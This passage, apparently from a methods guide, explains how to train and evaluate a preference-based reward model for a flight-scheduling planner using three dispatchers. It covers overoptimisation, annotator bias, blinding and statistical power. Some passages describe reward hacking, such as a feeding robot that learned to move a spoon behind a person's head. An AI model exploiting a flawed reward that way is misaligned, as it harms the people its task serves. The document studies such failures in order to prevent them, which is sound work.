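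With random errors like these, choosing from more plans still improves the result, though by less than the scores suggest. In practice, optimising for longer can make the result worse. The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The score from the large model first rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. When the language model wrote n answers and the reward model picked the best, the true gain followed

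R = d(a − bd).

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence. The KL divergence is the average of the drift term log(π / π_ref) from the training objective. The constants a and b depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at d = a/b.

Gao and colleagues also found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same ones four times didn't. These were GPT-3 models trained to judge answers to all kinds of instructions, so the threshold doesn't apply to a model with a few weights, such as the landing model that Katz and colleagues fitted with about 40 answers.

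More recent work estimates how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive that the greatest possible gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K)),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. They tested how the gain depends on M with 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a large reward model. For the smallest model trained on these labels, √(log M) explained 99% of the variation in the best gain, while a straight line in M explained 57%. If every comparison is relevant to every order, collecting ten times as many as the dispatchers' 145 different pairs would raise the maximum gain by only about a fifth.

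The formula also implies that a planner trained on few comparisons should stay close to its starting point. Aouad and colleagues recommend a drift from that point of about log(pM), where p is the share of possible plans that suit a given order. When p is small, judgements about one order are little help in judging the next. The last column below converts each drift into the number of plans from which the reward model could pick the best.

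| Share p | Recommended drift for 145 pairs | Equivalent choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | Best of about 390 plans |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | Best of about 38 plans |
| 0.01 | 0.4 | Best of about 3 plans |

The theory gives only the approximate size of the drift, and nobody knows p for flight schedules. The experiments also used no human labels, and none used fewer than 600 comparisons. Still, the table suggests that a team with 145 pairs should start by choosing the best of a few plans rather than the best of several hundred.

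A weak reward model makes over-optimisation worse. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared reward models that agreed with the true preference on 73.6%, 85.7% and 95.2% of pairs, and over-optimisation was most visible with the weakest.

But high accuracy doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 comparisons each. For each task, they then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

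| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the spoon approached the person's mouth from the front in almost all the training examples. The reward model learned to give higher rewards for a lower signed distance, which becomes negative once the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot tried to move the spoon behind the person's head. A delivery planner could make a similar mistake. If the delivery was late in every training plan, the model might learn that fewer hours late is always better, and then reward a plan that delivers 20 hours early, when nobody is there to unload.

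Training several models can help identify such plans. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) trains separate copies of a planner on different parts of the data and favours the outputs on which the copies agree. The three dispatchers' data would give each copy only about 75 answers, so the copies might disagree about many good plans too. With so little data, it may be more useful to train several small reward models and send a dispatcher the plans on which their scores differ most.

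### Learning the expert instead of the task

A model can also predict answers by learning who gave them. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) tested this on three sets of language questions written by crowd workers: OpenBookQA, on science; CommonsenseQA, on everyday reasoning; and MNLI, on whether one sentence follows from another.

The researchers first told the model which worker had written each question. They then trained it without the questions from a group of five workers and tested it on those questions. The last column compares this accuracy with the accuracy on a random split of the same size.

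| Dataset | Workers | Questions | Accuracy without / with the worker's identity | Change for five unseen workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 84 | 5,457 | 52.2% / 56.4% | −23 to −12 points |
| CommonsenseQA | 132 | 11,096 | 53.6% / 55.3% | −10 to +7 points |
| MNLI | 380 | 402,517 | 82.9% / 84.5% | −5 to +3 points |

Giving a model the worker's identity raised its accuracy on all three datasets, although the gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance. A model could also often identify the most productive workers from their questions alone.

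A model might score lower on questions from workers absent from its training set because those workers wrote harder questions. To check, Geva and colleagues left out one productive worker at a time, then moved 10% to 30% of that worker's questions into the training set without changing the set's size. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on the worker's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points, so the model had not previously learned the worker's habits. On MNLI, which had more workers and far more questions, accuracy hardly changed.

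These workers wrote whole sentences, which show their personal style. A dispatcher who only clicks on one of two plans reveals less about who they are, but corrected plans and written comments could identify the dispatcher who made them.

In a later experiment, Yuan and colleagues varied the number of crowd workers. Their single reward model produced worse robot behaviour as the pool grew from 10 to 100 workers. They also tested PrefMoE, a mixture of four reward models in which a small network sets how much each model contributes to the score for each clip of robot behaviour. PrefMoE did about as well as the single model with ten workers and much better with 100, because it could represent conflicting preferences without averaging them.

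This suggests that three dispatchers with similar preferences don't need a mixture. However, the crowd workers in both studies were not specialists, and there is little comparable evidence for experts.

**Leaving out one expert at a time.** The delivery company can run a version of Geva and colleagues' test on its own dispatchers, Ana, Ben and Chloe. The team divides Chloe's 40 new pairs into four groups of ten, keeping pairs about the same order together. For each group, it trains two reward models on the same number of answers about orders outside that group. One model uses only Ana's and Ben's answers, and the other replaces some of these with Chloe's. Both models then predict Chloe's choices in the group.

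Suppose the model without Chloe's answers predicts 24 of the 40 choices correctly, and the model with them predicts 32, correcting ten mistakes and making two new ones. A split at least this uneven would arise by chance about 4% of the time, so Chloe probably has preferences that the others don't share. The team should then repeat the test for Ana and Ben.

Unless the planner is only for Chloe, the team needs to find out why her answers differ before pooling them with the others. Reliability weights can't explain the difference, because they favour answers that agree with the majority.

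If all three tests show little difference, the dispatchers probably judge plans in similar ways. But three people are a small sample, and as the variance formula showed, collecting more answers from them tells us little about how a fourth dispatcher would judge plans.

### Biases that every expert shares

Write w for the weight that an hour of lateness should have, c for an error that all the dispatchers share, and b_i for the personal deviation of dispatcher i. The answers depend only on the sum

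w + c + b_i.

If the right weight is 1 and the shared error is −0.5, the dispatchers give the same answers as they would if the right weight were 0.5 and they made no error. No analysis of those answers can tell the two cases apart.

Internal tests cannot reveal an error c that all the dispatchers share, because every such test compares their answers with other answers that contain the same error. The dispatchers will still agree with one another and repeat their own choices, the reward model will still predict their answers to new orders, and leaving out one dispatcher will make no difference. Adding colleagues with the same training and local rules averages out personal deviations but leaves c unchanged.

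*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) warns that fitting preference data more closely may amplify the biases in it, and that this concern applies to all preference-learning methods. For example, dispatchers who share a slight preference for avoiding Lisbon may still use it for a third of the flights where it would be convenient, while a planner trained on their preferences with a weak drift penalty may never use it.

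To find such a bias, the team needs evidence that doesn't depend on these dispatchers' judgement:

| Evidence | What it might reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes of past flights | Lisbon causes fewer delays than the dispatchers believe | The company has no outcomes for plans it never flew |
| Guidelines and regulations | The dispatchers allow less crew rest than the industry recommends | The guideline may be outdated or share the same bias |
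| People affected by the plans | Hospitals suffer more from late medicines than the dispatchers assume | Each group sees only its own costs |
| Experts from another institution | Dispatchers elsewhere use Lisbon routinely | They may share the profession's training and assumptions |

Suppose the dispatchers believe that one in five stops in Lisbon causes a delay, but company records show delays on 5 of 100 stops. The 95% interval runs from about 2% to 11%, well below their estimate. The team should still check when those flights took place. If dispatchers sent aircraft to Lisbon only in good weather, the records would make the airfield look more dependable than it is.

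Outcomes can correct a mistaken belief about how often flights are late, but they can't determine how much an hour's delay should count. That depends on values, so a disagreement between dispatchers and hospitals doesn't prove that either is wrong. Someone with the authority to set the company's priorities has to decide, after hearing from the people affected.

Outside experts should judge some of the 25 shared pairs without seeing the local experts' answers. If their choices consistently differ from the local experts' on one type of order, the team can ask both groups for their reasons and look for records that would settle any factual disagreement.

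### A procedure for the three dispatchers

1. **Split the data by problem.** The team should put all the judgements about one order, including repeats, on the same side of the split between training and testing. Otherwise a model might learn that plan B is good from one pair and get credit for predicting that B wins another. The team can divide the orders into five groups, train on four and test on the fifth, then rotate. It should calculate accuracy and log loss on the randomly chosen pairs, because the actively chosen ones are not typical.

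2. **Leave out each expert in turn.** The test described for Chloe shows whether the model depends on one person's habits.

3. **Compare a simple model with a complex one.** The team might compare a model with three weights and a small neural network on the same splits. The random pairs provide about 105 answers, so an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of roughly 4 points. If the network is only two points better, the simple model is the safer choice because dispatchers can read and correct it. *FLoRA* (2025) cites experiments in which irrelevant features and extra complexity led to a wrong reward function even with thousands of comparisons.

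4. **Stop training early.** For a reward model, the team should stop when the log loss on the test orders begins to rise. While training the planner, it should also watch the drift from the original planner, the probabilities of preferred and rejected plans, and any extreme rewards, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends. A rising reward is not evidence of improvement. The team can save the planner at several points and have a dispatcher compare its plans for ten orders with the original planner's, which takes about 20 minutes for each saved version. A drift penalty doesn't replace this check, because in Gao and colleagues' experiments its effect on true quality was much like that of stopping early.

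5. **Inspect the plans with the highest scores.** The team should generate about 1,000 plans for past orders and have a dispatcher read the 20 with the highest scores, along with the 20 whose scores differ most between reward models. It should look for features that keep recurring, such as very early arrivals, long explanations or the absence of one airfield. The dispatcher then compares the suspicious plans with ordinary good ones for the same orders. If the ordinary plans win, the team should add those answers to the training data, refit the reward model and inspect its new top plans.

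## Testing whether the planner has improved

After training, the team can show the new plans to Ana, Ben and Chloe and ask whether they approve. Their approval would show that the training worked as intended, but not that other dispatchers would agree or that the company's flights will run better. The three will probably approve, because the team adjusted the planner until it wrote plans they prefer. If they all avoid Lisbon because of the old strike, for example, they will approve a planner that never schedules a landing there.

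The three experts also know that a new planner is being tested, and they have an interest in its success because they spent hours helping to build it. Even without that interest, people sometimes accept plans they don't prefer, just as the air traffic controllers accepted advice they disagreed with.

| Stronger test | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| New problems | The planner does well only on orders like those in training |
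| Held-out experts | The planner has learned the habits of three people |
| Blind comparison with the old planner and with human plans | The judges favour the new planner because it is new |
| Measured outcomes | Plans that look good work badly |

### New problems

The team should set the test orders aside before any training. *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* held out 821 of 8,201 patient records and checked that none appeared in the data used for later training. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) used 73 cases for training and a separate 75 for evaluation.

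A delivery company can test its planner on orders that arrive after training ends, since these involve new customers, seasons and airfield closures. A random sample may contain few perishable orders, so the team should add more and report the results for perishable orders separately.

Test orders become less useful each time the team uses them to choose between versions of the planner. Suppose the team compares five versions with the old planner, using 50 judgements for each, and all five are only as good as the old one. The luckiest of the five will still win about 58% of its comparisons on average. The team should choose a version using one set of orders, then test only that version on another set.

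### Held-out experts

A held-out expert is someone whose judgements the team didn't use in training. This person also should not have corrected the prompt or written the rubric, because either would let their preferences influence the planner. The held-out expert judges the finished planner's plans, whereas the earlier leave-one-expert-out test checks whether a reward model can predict one expert's answers from the others'.

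Evaluators' prior opinions about AI can also affect their verdicts. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) excluded evaluators who had published on AI in psychiatry within the previous two years.

Holding back one of three dispatchers would remove a third of the team's training judgements, so it is usually better to borrow dispatchers from another depot or company, who can each judge 25 pairs in about an hour. If they reject the new plans mainly when Lisbon would have been convenient, the planner has probably learned a local habit.

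A planner for one operator doesn't need this test, only that operator's blind choices on new orders.

### Blind comparison with the old planner and with human plans

For each test order, the team collects a plan from the old planner, one from the new planner and one from a dispatcher. Experts rank the three without knowing who or what wrote them. The team compares the new planner's rankings with the old planner's to see whether training improved the planner, and with the dispatcher's to see how it measures up to current practice.

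As in the training sessions, the format must not reveal a plan's source. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), the AI tended to list more possible diagnoses than physicians, so the researchers cut both lists to the same length. They also used a language model to put all the management plans into one template. Ordinary code can put flight schedules into one template without accidentally changing their content.

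Explanations can also reveal the source. The main analysis in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) used answers without citations, because citation style might show which company's system had written each answer.

The team can check the blinding by asking experts to guess the source of each plan after they have ranked it. For *MedCaseAgent* (2026), 32 clinicians each tried to pick out the machine-written report in five pairs of medical case reports. Twenty-six of them were right in at most three pairs, which is the number expected if everyone had guessed, because a guesser has a 26 in 32 chance of getting no more than three right.

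The human expert should also have the same information as the planner and enough time to make a good plan. In the audiology study, human audiologists and the AI held consultations with the same simulated patients, and four audiologists scored the transcripts without knowing which came from the AI. A schedule from the company's files makes a less fair comparison, because the dispatcher may have written it in five minutes or used information from a phone call that the planner didn't have.

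A language model is a risky substitute for the expert judges. In *Reliability of Large Language Model Generated Clinical Reasoning in Assisted Reproductive Technology* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2026), senior clinicians and GPT-4o rated machine-written reasoning about infertility cases. The clinicians gave clearly higher ratings to reasoning generated from a prompt with six varied, carefully written examples, but GPT-4o's ratings did not reflect the difference. A newer model's ratings might, but the team would have to verify that on its own plans.

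### The infertility treatment study

*The Alignment Paradox* shows how much the choice of test can matter. It used 8,201 records from one hospital in Chengdu, China. A language model had to use a patient's history and test results to write a diagnosis, choose a treatment strategy and a hormone protocol, set the starting dose and explain its reasoning.

The researchers first used supervised learning to train an 8-billion-parameter medical model on the doctors' recorded decisions. GPT-4o wrote the accompanying reasoning, following examples edited by physicians. The researchers then tried three ways to improve the supervised model: DPO, GRPO with a reward for matching the recorded decisions, and a prompt containing treatment guidelines.

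According to an earlier preprint of *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, the researchers made the DPO pairs by labelling the recorded answer as preferred and the supervised model's answer as rejected. No physician compared the plans. The pairs included 300 cases in which the model had already chosen the recorded treatment strategy and hormone protocol, and these may have taught the model more about wording than about treatment.

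The table shows the results on the 821 test records. The average covers the type of infertility, the treatment strategy and the hormone protocol.

| Method | Average accuracy | Treatment strategy correct | At least one diagnosis matched | All diagnoses matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 76.7% | 73.8% | 87.5% | 16.1% |
| DPO | 76.0% | 75.0% | 41.3% | 4.6% |
| GRPO | 77.1% | 76.5% | 89.4% | 20.3% |
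| Guidelines in the prompt | 75.0% | 74.8% | 87.2% | 16.1% |

DPO halved the rate of partly correct diagnoses, but its average accuracy hardly changed because the average did not include diagnosis. A second pass through the training data cut DPO's share of correct treatment strategies from 75% to 12%.

GRPO scored best overall, but its lead over supervised training was small. Even its 2.7-point gain on treatment strategy could be due to chance after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. GRPO also did worse on some kinds of case, including standard ICSI, in which a laboratory injects a single sperm into an egg.

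Two specialists in reproductive medicine who co-wrote the study then reviewed 100 cases blind. For each case, they saw the supervised model's answer, GRPO's answer and the treatment decision in the patient's record. GPT-4o had written the reasoning for the recorded decision, and specialists had edited it, so that all three answers had the same format. The review did not include DPO.

| Answer | Chosen as best |
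|---|---|
| Supervised model | 51.2% |
| GRPO | 26.2% |
| Recorded treatment decision | 22.6% |

The specialists therefore ranked the two models in the opposite order from the automatic evaluation. They also gave the supervised model slightly higher ratings for reasoning (4.17 against 4.08 out of 5) and for the feasibility of the treatment (4.21 against 4.09). The researchers suggest that GRPO improved the final answers but worsened the reasoning, which its reward did not measure.

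The evidence for this reversal is weaker than the percentages make it look. When choosing between the two models, one specialist favoured the supervised model 77.5% of the time and the other 54%. Their ratings had a weighted kappa of 0.05, although kappa is hard to interpret here because most ratings were 4. The preprint reported statistically significant differences in reasoning and feasibility. The published version reported the same average ratings, but neither difference was significant under a different test and a stricter correction. A team can avoid this ambiguity by choosing its analysis before seeing the results.

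The study also doesn't show that the preferred plans were better for patients. The automatic scores measured agreement with one hospital's past decisions, and the specialists judged only text. Nobody measured pregnancies or complications under the models' plans. The researchers say that the preference is not evidence of clinical superiority and that neither model is ready for use. The specialists flagged unsupported statements in 18.5% of their reviews of the supervised model's answers and 15% of their reviews of the GRPO model's answers. Most of the 67 flagged statements were harmless, but 10 could have led to unsafe care.

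### What 100 judgements from two experts are worth

Suppose two held-out dispatchers each compare the old and new planners on 50 orders, and together they prefer the new planner in 65% of cases. If the 100 judgements were independent, the 95% margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 100) = 0.09.

The interval would run from 56% to 74%, and the new planner would look clearly better.

However, answers from one dispatcher share that dispatcher's tastes. Write ρ for the correlation between two judgements by the same expert, and m for the number of judgements each expert makes. The variance of the average is then larger than for independent judgements by a factor called the design effect:

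design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. The 100 judgements carry as much information as 100 / 3.45 = 29 independent ones, and the margin grows to 17 points. The interval now runs from 48% to 82%, so the profession as a whole may have no preference for the new planner.

A correlation of 0.05 sounds negligible, but it means that dispatchers' personal rates of preferring the new planner have a standard deviation of about 11 points. This is the between-expert variation from the earlier variance formula, and only more experts can average it out:

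| Experts | Judgements each | Equivalent independent judgements | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 29 | 17 points |
| 2 | 500 | 39 | 15 points |
| 4 | 25 | 45 | 14 points |
| 10 | 10 | 69 | 11 points |

With two experts, the equivalent number cannot exceed 2 / 0.05 = 40. If the planner will serve only those two people, the 9-point margin is about right.

Even the 17-point margin is optimistic for any group of dispatchers beyond these two. It depends on a correlation of 0.05, which the team assumed and cannot estimate from only two people. If the team instead estimates the variation from the two dispatchers' own rates, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 12.7. For example, if one dispatcher prefers the new planner 60% of the time and the other 70%, the standard error is 5 points and the margin is 64 points, so almost any rate is possible. The calculation also assumes that the two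 are a random sample of dispatchers, but they are colleagues from one depot.

In the infertility study, the two specialists' rates of 77.5% and 54% imply a correlation of roughly 0.11 between choices made by the same specialist. About 155 of their 200 first choices went to either of the two models, and at that correlation they carry only as much information as about 16 independent choices. The published interval for the supervised model's 51.2% runs from 44% to 58%, which is what 200 independent judgements would give.

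More elaborate analyses can have the same weakness. In *An Agentic Generative Large Language Model for Treatment Planning of Colorectal Cancer* (2026), five oncologists rated 237 plans for 79 patients without knowing whether a model or an oncologist had written them. The statistical analysis used a separate baseline for each oncologist and each patient to account for strict raters and difficult cases, but it did not account for differences in how strongly the oncologists preferred one source of plans to another. A team with few experts should therefore also report each expert's results separately.

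### Plans people prefer and plans that help them

The new plans may not work better even if every expert prefers them. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* with 300 questions, half maths problems and half trivia questions that required several facts. Language models wrote two step-by-step plans for each question.

The 126 participants came from university courses and online forums. For each question, they could pick which of two plans they expected to help more, but the software gave them one of the two at random. They had three minutes to answer by following that plan, using a calculator or a web search. The experiment produced 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to follow a plan.

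A skilled participant may succeed even with a poor plan, so Balepur and colleagues estimated skill and difficulty together:

P(correct at the first attempt) = σ(γ(θ − β)).

Here θ is the participant's skill, β is the difficulty of the question with that plan, and γ sets how strongly skill affects the result. The model also used the time people took to reach correct answers. Of two plans for the same question, the one with the lower β was more helpful.

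The table shows how often different methods picked the more helpful plan. Guessing would give 50%.

| Method | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' majority preference | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o's prediction | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o's own success with each plan | 57.3% | 62.7% |
| Six reward models | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |

Participants generally did about as well with the plan they had rejected as with the one they had chosen, so individual taste does not explain the poor match. They tended to prefer short plans and, for trivia, plans that repeated words from the question. In one basketball problem, most people preferred a plan that began with the season's total points, but only 30% of those who followed it answered correctly on the first attempt, compared with 100% of those who followed the other plan.

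Some of the mismatch is noise, since only eight or nine people on average tried each plan. If one plan succeeds 80% of the time and the other 60%, nine attempts at each would identify the better one only about 83% of the time. The participants also weren't experts. A dispatcher who has watched thousands of schedules succeed or fail should be better at predicting which plan will work. But dispatchers rarely see what would have happened under the plan they rejected, so the company should test their predictions too.

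### Measured outcomes

The team should agree with the dispatchers in advance on a few outcomes to measure, such as hours late, total cost, missed crew rest and last-minute changes. It can first run old and new plans through a simulator with recorded weather and delays. However, the simulator's results depend on its designers' assumptions. The brachytherapy test had a similar limitation, because its dose figures were calculated and did not show how patients recovered.

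The next step is a trial in real operations. If dispatchers decide which orders go to the new planner, they may give it the easy ones, so software should assign orders at random. A dispatcher still approves every plan. When orders share aircraft and crews, the team can randomise whole weeks instead, but it then has to analyse each week's orders as a cluster, much as it would one expert's judgements.

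Outcome trials need many flights. If lateness has a standard deviation of 3 hours, detecting an average improvement of half an hour with 80% probability takes about 565 independent flights under each planner. The trial needs no extra judgements from experts, so it is practical for a busy company with few of them. Disasters will still be too rare to compare.

Preferences still matter when outcomes are good. A planner might reduce lateness by giving crews schedules that are legal but exhausting, and the dispatchers' objections may be the first sign of the problem.

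### A release checklist

| Check | What the team needs before release |
|---|---|
| Analysis plan | The main measure, the treatment of ties and the number of judgements, all fixed before testing |
| Hard constraints | No violations in 1,000 plans for new orders, which suggests a true rate below about 0.3%, plus a coded check on every live plan |
| New problems | Results for each important kind of order, with none clearly worse than under the old planner |
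| Held-out experts | Judgements from several people outside the training group, reported person by person |
| Blind comparison | An interval above 50% against the old planner, after allowing for clustering |
| Serious faults | An expert's grade for each fault found, and no unresolved fault that could endanger people or cargo |
| Outcomes | Simulated results no worse than the old planner's, and a plan for a randomised trial |
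| Fallback | A working copy of the old planner and a named person who can switch back to it |

The blind comparison is hard to pass with few experts. With 25 judgements from each of three outside dispatchers and a correlation of 0.05, the new planner has to win about 66% of the comparisons to pass. A 60% win rate wouldn't show that the new planner is worse, but the team should limit its use to a trial in which a dispatcher can see both planners' plans.

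### What to monitor in use

The team should record how often dispatchers edit or reject a plan, and which step they change. Suppose they edited 20% of plans during the trial. If they edit more than 32 of the next 100, the increase is unlikely to be due to chance, and the team should look for a cause, such as a new airfield or a different mix of cargo.

A falling edit rate is harder to interpret, because the planner may have improved or the dispatchers may have stopped reading its plans carefully. To find out which, the software can occasionally withhold the planner's version until a dispatcher has planned the order. Another dispatcher then compares the two plans without knowing which one the planner made.

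The team should also track the trial outcomes separately for each kind of order, and count how many plans the coded check blocks. Every few months, it can repeat a small blind comparison on recent orders with at least one held-out expert. Any retrained version, even one trained on only a few new judgements, has to go through the release checklist again. If a serious fault appears, the named person should switch back to the old planner before investigating.
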